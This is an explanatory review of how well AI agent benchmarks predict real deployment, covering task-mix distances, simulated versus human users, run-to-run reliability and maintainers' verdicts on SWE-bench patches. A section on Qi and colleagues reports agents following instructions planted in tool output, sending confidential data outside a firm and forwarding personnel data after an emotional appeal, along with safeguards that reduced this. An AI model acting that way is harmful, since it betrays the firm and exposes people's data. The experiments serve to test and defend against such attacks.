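| Management | 88% | 1.4% |
| Legal | 70% | 0.3% |
| Architecture and engineering | 71% | 0.7% |

Wang and colleagues calculate the shares of examples from a total of 19,179 but don't explain how they reached that total. Most tasks belong to more than one job family, so the total may include a task once for each family. Based on that total, legal work has about 60 examples across all 43 benchmarks combined. Wang and colleagues attribute the pattern to convenience, saying that benchmark makers prefer tasks they can describe in a short instruction and check automatically.

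Together, the benchmarks cover 13 of 23 job families (56.5%) and 35 of 41 skills (85.4%). These figures are generous because a single task is enough to count a category as covered. A benchmark's size has little to do with its coverage. WebShop, a simulated online shop, has 12,251 tasks and covers two job families, while GDPval, a set of professional assignments from OpenAI, has 220 tasks and covers 11. SWE-bench covers three. Reweighting can't make up for the ten job families that no benchmark covers.

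Benchmarks cover skills just as unevenly. They concentrate on getting information and working with computers. Wang and colleagues weight each occupation by how important a skill is to it, and by that measure these two skills account for 3.1% and 2.4% of employment. Most jobs involve interacting with other people, but few benchmark tasks require it.

Wang and colleagues also warn that a task can belong to a field without being typical of it. A benchmark task labelled as accounting may leave out most of the context an accountant would have to deal with. About 27% of the tasks they examined needed only one skill, and 8.5% drew on more than three job families. The shares could therefore understate the mismatch with real accounting.

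However, the labour market is an odd standard for forecasting how well agents will perform in use, because an occupation's share of workers can differ from its share of requests to agents. Only 7.6% of workers have computing jobs, but if programmers use agents far more than lawyers do, a benchmark full of programming tasks could match deployment quite well. To predict whether agents will perform as well in use as on a benchmark, an auditor needs to know what people ask them to do. The audit is better evidence about which occupations would benefit from current agent development, which is also one of its stated aims.

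### Agent benchmarks and the logs of a working agent

*REALCLAWBENCH* (Lv, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared benchmarks with 76,155 logged sessions from OpenClaw, open-source software for running an agent that reads and edits files and runs commands on a computer. The agent had tools available in all of these sessions. The study sorted the sessions and each benchmark's tasks into the same categories, then used the Jensen-Shannon divergence (JSD) to measure how much the mix of categories differed between them.

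Let p be a category's share of the sessions, b its share of the benchmark, and m the average of p and b. Then

JSD = ½ Σ p log₂(p/m) + ½ Σ b log₂(b/m), with both sums over all categories.

Suppose half of all requests are for fixing code and half for searching files, while a benchmark has 90% code fixes and 10% searches. The averages m are 0.7 and 0.3. The first sum is 0.5 log₂(0.5/0.7) + 0.5 log₂(0.5/0.3) = 0.126, and the second is 0.9 log₂(0.9/0.7) + 0.1 log₂(0.1/0.3) = 0.168. The JSD is half their total, or 0.147. A benchmark with 70% code fixes and 30% searches would have a JSD of 0.030. The JSD is 0 if the two mixes are the same, and 1 if they have no category in common.

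Lv and colleagues also used the logs to build a benchmark, RealClawBench, and included it in the comparison. The table shows the distances from the original sessions and from 11,638 later ones. The last column gives a score out of 8 for how explicit the instructions are.

| Benchmark | JSD, original sessions | JSD, later sessions | Explicitness of instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| RealClawBench | 0.146 | 0.120 | 6.37 |
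| WildClawBench (tasks for OpenClaw) | 0.283 | 0.336 | – |
| Claw-Eval (tasks for OpenClaw) | 0.335 | 0.402 | 3.20 |
| WorkArena (business software) | 0.607 | 0.710 | – |
| SWE-bench (code repair) | 0.615 | 0.640 | 3.85 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 (command line) | 0.905 | 0.922 | 4.73 |
| WebArena (websites) | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.38 |
| OSWorld (desktop computer use) | 1.000 | 1.000 | – |

We would expect RealClawBench to be close to the sessions that supplied its tasks. It is also the closest benchmark to the later sessions, which supplied none of them, so its lead isn't simply a result of comparing tasks with their own sources. But all the sessions, earlier and later, are by employees of the organisation that runs this installation of OpenClaw, with no outside customers or members of the public. Lv and colleagues therefore present the distances as a comparison with one group of users. The distances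 provide little evidence about an agent that books travel or answers customers.

### How the categories affect the distances

WebArena and OSWorld have the largest possible distance from the OpenClaw sessions because none of their tasks fall into a category that occurs in those sessions. Lv and colleagues note that this doesn't make the tasks unrealistic, since the categories are designed for OpenClaw. The same two benchmarks look fairly broad in the labour-market audit by Wang and colleagues, where WebArena covers nine job families and OSWorld seven. SWE-bench covers three, although it is much closer to the OpenClaw logs.

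The intermediate distances are also less informative than they look. Lv and colleagues also report the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between the shares. For SWE-bench, this distance is 0.804 and the JSD is 0.615, which is exactly what the formulas give if every SWE-bench task falls into one category that makes up 19.6% of the sessions. The figures for WorkArena and Terminal-Bench also fit a single category for each benchmark, making up 20.2% and 2.9% of the sessions respectively.

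It seems that all the tasks in each of these benchmarks received one label, so the distance shows only how common that label is in the logs. Terminal-Bench may be far from the sessions mainly because its label is narrow. Wang and colleagues, who used another edition of the benchmark, found tasks from nine job families in it.

The choice of categories probably also explains why Lv and colleagues give two distances between RealClawBench's task mix and the same 76,155 sessions. The distance is 0.146 where they compare RealClawBench with other benchmarks and 0.029 where they check whether their selection distorted the mix. They don't reconcile the two figures. According to their appendix, they sorted the sessions and every benchmark into a shared set of categories for the first figure. For the second, they converted existing labels into five broad task types, such as code fixing and file creation.

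Merging categories can lower the JSD but never raise it, because differences within a merged category disappear. In the example above, if code fixes and file searches both counted as "work on files", the distance of 0.147 would fall to 0. SWE-bench's 0.615 should therefore be compared with 0.146. The figure of 0.029 means only that the five broad types kept roughly their original shares.

### What a benchmark made from real requests leaves out

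RealClawBench has 281 tasks, fewer than four for every thousand sessions in the original logs. Lv and colleagues first removed automatic messages and other material that didn't come from users, which left 40,713 sessions. They then dropped sessions that contained secrets, repeated an earlier request, were too short, or only continued earlier work, which left 6,995. Of these, 5,260 had a result that a program could check. The team built 414 draft tasks from them, each with a reconstructed set of files and a checking program, and kept 281 after a manual review.

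Lv and colleagues compared the final tasks with the original sessions by task type and by the number of user messages, available tools and tool calls. The JSD was below 0.05 for each feature. But none of these features captures what the filters were designed to remove. The filters were more likely to remove tasks that depended on private services, passwords or the state of a graphical interface, and tasks that called for subjective or aesthetic judgement. A benchmark can therefore keep the original share of file-creation tasks even if it loses every request for a slide deck that looks good.

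Some of the filters probably make the benchmark easier than real use. One removed failed or unclear sessions without a checkable result, which may well include requests the agent could not complete in real use. Another removed very short requests, which are often vague.

Lv and colleagues argue that real requests are hard to turn into a benchmark partly because users leave so much unsaid, so they also rewrote each request as an instruction that makes sense on its own. One of the resulting tasks asks for an animated video script about the chain rule in calculus and specifies the exact output path, seven named scenes, the picture's width and height in pixels, and a white background.

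The explicitness score measures this kind of detail by counting how many of eight features an instruction has, such as naming an existing folder, setting a constraint or stating when the job is done. A program detects these features by matching patterns in the text. Constraints appear in 91.8% of RealClawBench instructions and 42.3% of SWE-bench issues. Lv and colleagues take RealClawBench's high score as a sign that it is close to real use, but they don't report the score for the users' original messages. Some of the explicitness may come from rewriting those messages. If so, RealClawBench would match deployment's task mix better than its operating conditions.

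Automatic checking also affects what counts as success. In one task, the agent had to stop a login program from revealing access tokens in its error messages. Of 44 attempts, 26 failed. Some failures were serious, such as deleting core functions of the program, but in others the agent had mostly fixed the leak and only omitted a confirmation message that the checker required. A developer would probably have accepted some of those fixes.

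Lv and colleagues tested 14 models. The best, Claude Opus 4.7, solved 65.8% of the tasks on average over three runs, and GPT-5.5 solved 65.0%. The team then used the same procedure to produce 34 new tasks from the later logs. GPT-5.5 solved 71.6% of these and Claude Opus 4.7 solved 61.8%. With so few tasks, each of the new figures has a standard error of about 8 points, so the change in ranking means little. The new tasks show that an organisation can keep renewing a benchmark from its own logs, although the filters will remove most of its users' requests.

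### Requirements that few benchmarks test

An organisation without such logs can still check whether existing benchmarks test what its work requires. *Agent Benchmarks Fail Public Sector Requirements*, by Rystrøm, Schmitz and colleagues, does this for government bodies, using criteria derived from research on public administration and automation. The criteria require tasks to be realistic, relevant to the public sector and linked as in a real process, so that later steps depend on earlier ones. They also require benchmarks to report cost and fairness as well as success.

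They also want the mix of tasks to match real work. Public servants spend only a small part of their time deciding cases, and much more on administration and coordination. Reviews of failed government algorithms, such as the one in the Dutch benefits scandal, often find that too much attention went to the decision and too little to the steps before and after it. A benchmark made up only of decisions would also miss those steps.

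Rystrøm and colleagues collected more than 1,300 papers and used a language model to apply the criteria one after another. Of the 640 papers that entered this screening, 518 dealt with agents, 308 of those had realistic tasks, 94 of those linked the tasks into a process, and eight of those were specific to the public sector. None of the eight reported both cost and fairness.

The count of zero is fairly reliable, because only one of the 518 agent papers, on any subject, reported both measures. The earlier counts are less certain. Human reviewers labelled 54 papers as a check, and their agreement with the model on whether a benchmark follows a process was weak (0.29 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect). The model accepted 27% of the papers on this criterion and the humans accepted 9%, so the count of 94 is probably too high. For relevance to the public sector, the model accepted 15%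 and the humans 23.5%, so the count of eight may leave out some suitable benchmarks.

For forecasting, the figure of eight matters more than the figure of zero, because whether a benchmark reports cost doesn't affect how closely its tasks resemble a tax office's. A suite that failed only the cost-reporting criterion could still predict success rates well.

Qi and colleagues reached a similar conclusion from a much smaller audit. The current version of their coverage table adds a seventh benchmark, AgentDojo, which tests whether agents resist planted instructions. Of the table's 21 ratings for operational constraints, social context and the severity of consequences, 17 are "minimal", four are "partial" and none is "primary".

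AgentDojo, the one new benchmark, received two of the four partial ratings, so it did better on these dimensions than any of the original six. This makes it more likely that the original selection exaggerated the problem, although AgentDojo also has no meaningful coverage of social context. Qi and colleagues report no measure of agreement between raters.

### Whether a different mix means a different score

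Whether these mismatches distort scores depends on how well agents do on the over-represented tasks. Wang and colleagues provide some evidence from records of agents' attempts at the benchmark tasks. They split each attempt into steps and measured a task's complexity by the number of steps. Even in software engineering, one of the agents' best fields, success fell sharply as complexity rose. Outside computing, business and office work, few tasks had more than six steps. If real work in these other fields takes more steps, the benchmark scores probably overestimate how well agents would do it.

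Agents struggled with both finding information and coordinating with other people. Compared with the labour market, benchmarks contain too little coordination, which would make their scores too high, and too much information-gathering, which would make them too low. Wang and colleagues don't estimate which effect is larger. Their records also come from different agents with different harnesses, so a difference between two skills could partly be a difference between the agents tested on them.

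RealClawBench allows a cleaner test, because every model attempted the same tasks with the same harness. Three of the 14 models show how much the results differ by type of task:

| Type of task | Share of benchmark | Claude Opus 4.7 | MiMo V2.5 Pro | Gemma 4 31B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| File creation | 20.3% | 66.1% | 54.4% | 25.1% |
| Code fixing | 22.4% | 58.7% | 61.4% | 47.6% |
| Querying data or code | 31.3% | 68.6% | 59.8% | 56.1% |
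| Running commands | 8.5% | 65.3% | 63.9% | 52.8% |
| Building projects | 17.4% | 70.1% | 63.9% | 44.9% |
| All tasks | 100% | 65.8% | 60.1% | 45.7% |

If the benchmark had contained only its code-fixing tasks, its JSD from the full set would have been 0.58, almost as large as SWE-bench's distance from the OpenClaw sessions. This narrower benchmark would have understated Claude Opus 4.7's performance by 7 points (58.7% instead of 65.8%). Ten of the 14 models would have scored lower and four higher, with changes between −8.2 and +4.9 points. MiMo V2.5 Pro would have moved from third place to first, but the new order could be due to chance, because with only 63 code-fixing tasks the standard error of each score is about 6 points.

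The effect is much larger for other models and other mixes. Gemma 4 31B would have scored 25.1% on file creation alone and 56.1% on querying alone. The same distance in content, as measured by the JSD, can therefore accompany a small error in one model's score and a large error in another's, so the JSD can't be used to predict the size of the error.

This test only compares five types of task, all requested by OpenClaw users and checkable by a program. It can't show how the models would have done on the requests that the filters removed, or on the original wording of the ones that remained.

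## Experiments that change one testing condition at a time

A researcher could measure how much the wording of a request matters by giving one agent the same tasks in the users' own words and in rewritten form, then scoring all the results by the same rule. Researchers have run similar experiments on how information reaches the agent, who plays the user, what happens when tools fail, and how results vary when the agent repeats a task. Other conditions, such as whether the agent recognises that it is being tested, are harder to vary.

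These experiments measure how much a condition affects an agent's performance when it occurs. Forecasting the agent's performance in deployment also requires knowing how often the condition occurs. If tool faults lower the success rate by 20 percentage points on the requests they affect, they lower the overall rate by one point when they affect 5% of a firm's requests and by ten points when they affect half. The firm can find that share in its own records, but not in an experiment where the researchers decided when tools would fail.

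### Instructions that arrive in pieces

Benchmarks usually give the whole instruction at the start, while people often begin with a vague request and add details later. *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (Laban and Hayashi, 2025) measured how this difference affects language models. The study took 600 instructions from existing benchmarks, covering six kinds of task such as writing code, querying databases and solving maths problems, and split each into pieces. In one problem, the model must work out how long Jay needs to make 60 snowballs if he makes 20 an hour and two melt every 15 minutes. In the split version, the user first asks only how long it will be until Jay is ready for a snowball fight, and gives the numbers in later messages.

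Laban and Hayashi tested 15 models, with ten runs per instruction, in three settings: the original instruction, the instruction split into pieces and given in one bulleted message, and the same pieces spread over a conversation. In the conversation, a small language model, GPT-4o-mini, played the user and revealed at most one piece per message. The bulleted message served as a control, because the models would have done badly on it too if splitting the instruction had lost or garbled information.

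The models did about 95% as well with the bulleted message as with the original, but their scores were on average 39% lower, in relative terms, when the pieces of the instruction came one at a time. For example, GPT-4.1's score fell from 96.6% to 72.6% on code and from 93.0% to 46.0% on database queries. Every model, including the two that reason at length before answering, did worse on every kind of task. In a smaller test with two models, splitting an instruction into just two messages was enough to hurt performance.

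The models mostly lost reliability rather than ability. Laban and Hayashi compared each model's good runs on an instruction (the 90th percentile of its scores) with its bad runs (the 10th percentile). When the models received an instruction in pieces, one at a time, scores on good runs fell by only 16%, but the gap between good and bad runs more than doubled, to about 50 points. The models tended to guess missing details, answer too early and stick to that answer. Repeating all the information in a final message helped only partly. On four of the tasks, it raised GPT-4o's average from 59.1% to 76.6%, still below the 93.0% it scored with the original instruction.

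Laban and Hayashi suspect that the losses are larger in real use, because their simulated user always stayed on topic and eventually supplied all the information needed. A model also got credit if any of its attempts during the conversation was correct. But the simulated user didn't point out wrong guesses, as a real user can, and just gave the next piece of information. The models tested all date from 2025 or earlier, and most of the tasks required a written answer rather than work with tools, so the 39% figure can't be applied directly to current agents. Still, a loss on every model and every task is good evidence that the condition matters.

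### Simulated customers and human ones

In τ-bench, a language model plays the customer. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) replaced that model with 451 people recruited online, who role-played the customers in all 165 tasks, with three conversations per task. The GPT-5.2 agent, the instructions and the automatic check of the result stayed the same. Zhou and colleagues also ran the tasks with 31 language models as the customer.

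The agent succeeded 63.6% of the time with real people. It did better with most general-purpose models in their place, reaching 77.8% with the most favourable ones. This 14-point gap comes from the top of a group of 31 models, so the typical gap is smaller. The agent did worse with four models that developers had trained to imitate people than it did with real people. Zhou and colleagues attribute this to poor role-playing, and one of these models sometimes introduced itself as a customer service agent.

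Simulated customers made the agent's job easier. They tended to give a full name, email address and order number at once, while a person might give only a first name and wait for questions. Short messages made up 29% of people's turns but only 1% of GPT-4o's. People were less polite and more likely to accuse the agent of a mistake, whereas many simulators tried another approach without complaining.

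However, a simulator that sounds human doesn't necessarily give a more accurate success rate. Zhou and colleagues grouped the tasks by difficulty and compared success rates with each simulator to success rates with people. On average, the rates with different groups of people differed by 8.1 points. With GPT-4o, they differed from the rates with people by 9.6 points, although its writing style was less human than that of most general-purpose models. GPT-5.1 was closer to people in style and in its reactions to errors, but its success rates were 17.2 points off. On 50 tasks, a prompt that asked GPT-5-mini to behave more like the human customers made some features of its behaviour more realistic, but increased the error in its success rates from 18 to 29 points. An evaluator who wants to forecast success therefore has to check a simulator's success rates against those with people, as well as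 checking how human its behaviour is.

The choice of model to simulate the user also affects the score. In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) kept GPT-4o as the agent on τ-bench's 115 retail tasks and changed only the model that played the customer. The agent completed 67.0% of tasks when Claude Sonnet 3.7 played the customer and 75.9% when Claude Sonnet 4.5 did. Part of the difference may arise because the newer model saw the benchmark during training.

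Seshadri and colleagues then recruited people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria to play the customer in 18 of the tasks. They chose three tasks at each of six difficulty levels, from tasks the agent had failed in all five simulated runs to tasks it had passed in all five, so the average simulated success rate was 50%. With American participants, the agent succeeded 45.2% of the time, but this average partly cancelled out larger errors in opposite directions. The agent succeeded 30.8% of the time on the hardest tasks, where the simulated rate was 0%, and only 39.0% of the time on tasks where the simulated rate was 60%.

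The result for the hardest tasks is probably exaggerated, because Seshadri and colleagues appear to have used the same five runs to choose the tasks and to calculate the simulated success rate. An agent with a 20% chance of success on a task has about a one in three chance of failing five times in a row. Fresh simulated runs would probably have included some successes, so the gap would have been smaller. Reusing the runs can't easily explain why people had less success than the simulator on the moderately difficult tasks.

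The agent's success also depended on whom it served. It succeeded 50.6% of the time with White Americans who speak Standard American English and 39.4% of the time with Black Americans who speak African American Vernacular English. Among participants aged 55 or over, the rates were 52.1% and 33.4%, although the second group had only 22 people. Differences between countries were small and not statistically significant. A firm whose mix of customers differs from the test's could therefore see a different success rate even if the customers' requests were identical.

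The human success rates in both studies come from participants playing customers, so they are not deployment rates. A participant may forget a request on the instruction sheet and cause the agent to fail the automatic check, whereas real customers usually know what they want. In a sample of 45 failed conversations with people, Seshadri and colleagues blamed the user alone for 62% of the failures, compared with 40% in a matching sample with simulated users. Some of these user errors may come from role-playing, so tests with participants could understate success with real customers.

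Both teams also used only one agent in their main comparison between people and simulators, so their results can't show whether two agents would rank differently with people than with simulators. Zhou and colleagues recommend that evaluators test many agents with simulators, repeat a smaller set of tasks with people, and report whether the ranking stays the same.

Evaluators can also check whether a simulated user follows its instructions, using tests such as those in *UserProxyBench* (2026). If a simulated user reveals information too soon, invents facts or ends the conversation early, the agent faces a different task from the one the designers intended. This check can catch a badly run test, but a simulator that passes may still behave unlike any human customer.

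### Reworded instructions, changed formats and tool faults

In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, including recent ones such as GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. They used 165 tasks from GAIA, a benchmark for general assistants that browse the web and work with files, and 26 airline tasks from τ-bench. They left out τ-bench's other 24 airline tasks because an earlier audit had found errors in them.

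The researchers changed three conditions separately. First, they changed the wording of the instructions, using five paraphrases of each written by GPT-4o. Second, they changed the format of the tools, for instance by renaming parameters or writing dates differently. Third, they made tools fail with 20% probability, with faults such as timeouts and error responses. To score each change, they divided the success rate with the change by the success rate without it and capped the result at 1, so an agent whose success rate falls from 60% to 54% scores 0.9.

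Most models scored close to 1 for both tool faults and format changes. They handled paraphrases less well and with wide variation between models, although the latest ones were generally somewhat better. Rabanser and colleagues find it counterintuitive that models can handle real technical failures but have trouble with a harmless change of wording.

The good results for tool faults may depend on the kind of fault. When a tool reports a timeout, the agent can detect the problem and retry. A fault is more dangerous if the error message is misleading. *τ^τ-Bench* (Shi, Dhandhania and colleagues, 2026) includes a fault in which the system carries out a change and then reports a timeout. An agent that retries could charge a customer twice. In real use, an outage may also last for hours and affect every task in that time, so retrying helps less than it does with random faults.

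τ^τ-Bench tests whether AI agents can build a customer-service agent for a business. They work from the business's records and may have to question a simulated client or deal with a faulty system. The designers can switch seven such conditions on or off, so they can create two versions of a task that differ only in whether the system is faulty. The best agent, Claude Code with Claude Opus 5, built customer-service agents that passed 23.9% of the test conversations, while a reference version by human experts passed 82.2%. This 58-point gap combines the effects of all the benchmark's difficulties, so it can't be used to estimate the effect of faulty systems alone.

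Conditions also need to be tested in combination, as Qi and colleagues argue. If a vague request lowers success by 10 points and a broken search tool lowers it by 5, the two together could lower it by 40 if the agent needs the search tool to work out what the user meant. Seven on-or-off conditions have 128 combinations, so testing them all takes many more runs. Agents also differ in which tasks suit them. The review *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) notes that agent rankings vary with the sample of tasks, the mix of difficulty, the software that runs the test and the judge. It suggests variance component analysis, which splits the variation in scores into parts due to the agent, the task and their interaction. An evaluator can use it to check whether one agent is better overall or only suits the tasks in the test.

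### Repeated runs of the same task

An agent can pass a task on one run and fail it on the next, even if nothing in the test has changed. Evaluators describe this variation with pass@k, the probability that at least one of k runs succeeds, and pass^k, the probability that all k succeed. Pass@5 matters to a programmer who can pick the best of five attempts, while pass^5 matters to a firm that needs the same routine job done correctly on five consecutive days.

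Let p be the agent's success rate on a particular task. If its runs on that task are independent, pass^k for the task is pᵏ and pass@k is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. The score for a benchmark is the average over its tasks. Three agents with the same overall success rate of 80% can have very different values:

| Agent | Success rate | Pass^5 | Pass@5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% on every task | 0.80 | 0.33 | 1.00 |
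| 100% on half of the tasks, 60% on the others | 0.80 | 0.54 | 0.99 |
| 100% on four-fifths of the tasks, 0% on the others | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |

Raising the overall success rate to the fifth power is therefore the wrong way to calculate pass^5. It gives 0.33 for all three agents. An evaluator needs repeated runs of each task. With only a few runs per task, cubing the observed success rate still overestimates pass^3 on average. If an agent passes four of five runs, for example, this method gives 0.8³ = 0.51. An unbiased estimate is the share of all possible groups of three runs in which every run passed, which is 4 out of 10, or 0.40.

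In deployment, runs of the same task often aren't independent, because they share causes of failure. Suppose an agent succeeds 90% of the time on normal days and 40% of the time on the one day in five when a service it needs is slow. Its overall success rate is 80%. The chance that five runs on the same day all succeed is 0.8 × 0.9⁵ + 0.2 × 0.4⁵ = 0.47, compared with 0.8⁵ = 0.33 if the runs were independent. On a slow day, an average of three of the five runs fail. Runs are also dependent if one affects the next, for example because the agent leaves files in a mess or because the user rewords a request that went wrong. Benchmarks usually remove these links by restoring the same starting state before each run.

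Rabanser and colleagues ran each task five times. Where they could, they set the model's temperature to zero, which makes it choose the most likely next piece of text instead of picking at random. Results still varied because of factors such as rounding differences and load on the provider's servers. They measured consistency by averaging (2p − 1)² over the tasks, where p is the share of runs that succeeded. A task that always succeeds or always fails scores 1, and a task with four successes in five runs scores 0.36.

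No model was more than modestly consistent, and the newest ones did not reliably improve on both benchmarks. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, but that doesn't necessarily mean they were better, since an agent that fails every task every time gets a perfect consistency score. Rabanser and colleagues also combined consistency, robustness, and how well an agent's stated confidence matched its results into an overall score. They weighted the three parts equally, though another evaluator could weight them differently. Over 24 months of model releases, this score rose moderately on τ-bench and hardly at all on GAIA, while accuracy rose much faster.

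A benchmark score can still accurately predict an inconsistent agent's average success rate, but the average doesn't show whether the agent will fail on the same tasks every time or unpredictably. Rabanser and colleagues point out that this matters more when nobody checks the agent's work. An agent that fails unpredictably on 10% of tasks may be a useful assistant to a person who reviews its output, but unacceptable if it works alone.

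### Qi and colleagues' test of two safeguards

Qi and colleagues ran experiments to illustrate their proposal. First they gave Qwen3-8B, a small open model, 24 scenarios in a simulated office with five tools, including a database, a file editor and a messaging tool. The agent broke the rules in four scenarios. In two it followed instructions planted in a tool's output, in one it sent confidential data outside the firm, and in one it forwarded personnel data after an emotional appeal.

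Qi and colleagues then added two safeguards. First, they marked everything a tool returned as untrusted data and told the agent not to follow any instructions in it. Second, they added a gate that stopped risky actions, such as sending a message or changing a protected file, as if they were waiting for a person's approval. With both in place, violations in the same 24 scenarios fell from four to one, and the agent didn't refuse any more legitimate requests than before.

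This is weak evidence by itself. Only three scenarios changed, and if the changes were random, all three would be improvements one time in eight. The experiment also changed two safeguards at once, so it can't show how much each contributed. The gate's role is particularly unclear because Qi and colleagues count an attempted violation even if the gate stops it. The gate can therefore lower the count only if it, or its accompanying instructions, changes what the agent tries to do.

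In a second, larger experiment, Qi and colleagues added 76 scenarios to the original 24 and tested 13 systems from seven model families, with and without the safeguards. They used their severity grades to calculate a risk-weighted failure score, which is the total severity of the scenarios with violations divided by the total severity of all scenarios. The table shows four of the systems. The five property scores are from the test without safeguards, and each is one minus the violation rate.

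| | GLM-5 | Llama-3.1-8B | GPT-oss-20B | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reliability | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.89 | 1.00 |
| Robustness | 0.90 | 1.00 | 0.60 | 1.00 |
| Safety | 0.68 | 0.55 | 0.36 | 0.09 |
| Social-ethical alignment | 0.83 | 0.61 | 0.50 | 0.11 |
| Operational integrity | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.93 | 1.00 |
| Risk-weighted failure without safeguards | 0.153 | 0.216 | 0.418 | 0.462 |
| Risk-weighted failure with safeguards | 0.022 | 0.000 | 0.014 | 0.443 |

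Most systems scored nearly perfectly on reliability and operational integrity but badly on safety and social-ethical alignment. The May 2026 version of the paper is inconsistent about how low the safety scores were. The median is 0.23 based on its table, which has three systems above 0.50, but its text gives a median of 0.18 and lists GLM-5 as the only system above 0.50.

GPT-oss-20B and Qwen3-32B illustrate why a profile is more useful than a single score. Their risk-weighted failure scores without safeguards are similar, but Qwen3-32B resisted all 20 robustness attacks and handled only 2 of the 18 social-ethical alignment scenarios correctly, while GPT-oss-20B resisted 12 of the attacks and handled 9 of the scenarios correctly. At these rates, if a firm's difficult cases were 80% robustness attacks and 20% social-ethical scenarios, Qwen3-32B would handle 82% of them correctly and GPT-oss-20B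 58%. With the opposite mix, the figures would be 29% and 52%. This supports the claim that the mix of scenarios can decide which agent looks better.

The safeguards lowered the risk-weighted failure score of all 13 systems, although Qi and colleagues had designed them for a different model. Such a consistent result is unlikely to be due to chance. Two systems reached zero, including GPT-oss-120B, which improved the most, from 0.481. Qwen3-32B hardly improved, because most of its failures came from direct requests by the user, which marking tool output can't prevent. But each system attempted each scenario only once with the safeguards and once without, so a difference as small as Qwen3-32B's could easily be run-to-run variation. The 100 scenarios also include the 24 that inspired the safeguards, and all of them use the same simulated office. Qi and colleagues therefore describe their result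 as evidence that the safeguards transfer to other models, not to other kinds of work.

The experiments don't test the paper's main claim, that a representative set of scenarios predicts deployment better than an ordinary benchmark does. Qi and colleagues wrote the scenarios by hand instead of drawing them from deployment records, and deliberately made many of the new ones harder in order to distinguish between modern models that pass simpler tests. They also didn't compare scenarios that combine several pressures with versions that apply each pressure separately, so the results aren't direct evidence that agents fail more often when pressures coincide.

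Qi and colleagues say the natural next step is to use deployment logs. A direct test of their claim would need two test suites for the same agent, one that matches the mix of scenarios in a firm's records and one built in the usual way. The evaluator would record a forecast of the agent's failures from each suite before the firm deployed it, then compare both with the failures that occurred.

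## Benchmark scores and the verdicts of real reviewers, clients and users

A program scores most coding benchmarks, but in real software projects a person decides whether to use the code. Researchers can therefore show an agent's work to the people who would decide whether to accept it and compare their verdicts with the score. They can also measure whether the agent saves its users time.

### Maintainers' verdicts on SWE-bench patches

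In March 2026, METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, published such a comparison for SWE-bench Verified, the revised set of 500 SWE-bench tasks. It recruited four active maintainers (the people who decide what goes into a project's code) from three of the benchmark's 12 projects: scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest. They reviewed 296 patches, or code changes, that agents had written for 95 of the tasks. The agents used five models: Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5. METR did not tell the maintainers whether a person or a model had written each patch, although it concedes that the style may sometimes have given this away.

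Of the 296 patches, 265 had passed the benchmark's tests. The main analysis uses only these and assumes that maintainers would have rejected every patch that failed.

Reviewers are not perfectly consistent, so METR also gave the maintainers 47 of the original human patches, which the projects had already accepted. The maintainers accepted only 68% of them. METR therefore divides each agent's acceptance rate by 0.68, so a rate of 34% is adjusted to 50%.

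On average, the adjusted acceptance rate was 24.2 percentage points below the SWE-bench score. Without the adjustment, the gap was 34.9 points. If g is the average benchmark score and r is the average unadjusted acceptance rate, then g − r = 34.9 and g − r/0.68 = 24.2, so g is about 58% and r is about 23%. The adjusted acceptance rate, r/0.68, is about 33%. Maintainers therefore accepted about 39% of the patches that had passed the tests, or 58% after the adjustment.

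Dividing by 0.68 assumes that maintainers reject about a third of good patches but never accept a bad one. If they also accepted 10% of bad patches, 51% of the patches that passed the tests would be good, instead of 58%. The baseline is also uncertain because it comes from only 47 patches. Its 95% confidence interval runs from about 54% to 80%, which would put the gap between 16 and 29 points. METR's standard error of 2.7 points doesn't include this uncertainty, but the gap is large at either end of the range.

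The test results and the maintainers' verdicts covered the same patches for the same tasks, so the difference comes from the success criterion, not the task mix or the operating conditions. The maintainers rejected some patches for poor code quality, such as verbose code or a style that broke the project's rules, and others because they broke other code or did not fix the reported problem. METR had asked them to ignore missing tests, which favoured the agents. It got a similar result with a lower bar, which counted a patch as a success if the maintainer thought it was at least 80% of the way to being acceptable.

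METR does not claim that the agents were incapable of writing acceptable patches. Each agent had one attempt and received no feedback, whereas a human programmer usually revises a patch after review. Better instructions might also have fixed many of the style problems. In deployment, a developer could recover some of the rejected patches by asking for changes, though this would take the developer's time. The review was also not entirely realistic, since the issues were old and the maintainers lacked their usual automatic checks.

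### Whether the gap changes the order or the trend

METR also converted the results into 50% time horizons, measured in human working time:

| Model | Horizon according to the tests | Horizon according to maintainers |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 4 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 31 minutes | 6 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4 | 35 minutes | 4 minutes |
| GPT-5 | 39 minutes | 2 minutes |
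| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 50 minutes | 8 minutes |

Claude Sonnet 4.5 comes first by both criteria, but GPT-5 falls from second place to a tie with the oldest model. This fits METR's finding that GPT-5's code quality was substantially weaker than the Anthropic models'. The time horizons are rough estimates because SWE-bench tasks don't vary much in length, and differences of a few minutes between models could be due to chance. Still, buyers who care about readable code can't assume that the benchmark ranking will match their own.

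A higher score also didn't always mean more usable code. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the tests on 51 of the 95 tasks and Claude Opus 4 on 60, but the share of patches that maintainers accepted hardly improved. Most of the progress came from patches that now passed the tests and fell short only on code quality.

The evidence that the gap is widening is weak. Across the five models, the adjusted acceptance rate rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than the benchmark score, with a standard error of 5.5. Counting only models that were the best available at release, the difference falls to 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1. In scikit-learn, the acceptance rate rose faster than the score. The evidence for the gap itself is stronger, since it appears in all three projects, ranging from 18 points in scikit-learn to 43 in pytest.

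According to The Decoder's *Half of AI-written code that passes industry test would get rejected*, Joel Becker, one of the researchers, said that AI capabilities double every three to six months, so even a tenfold gap closes quickly. That would make the gap a delay, provided that agents improve as fast by the maintainers' standard as they do on tests. METR's data can't settle whether they do.

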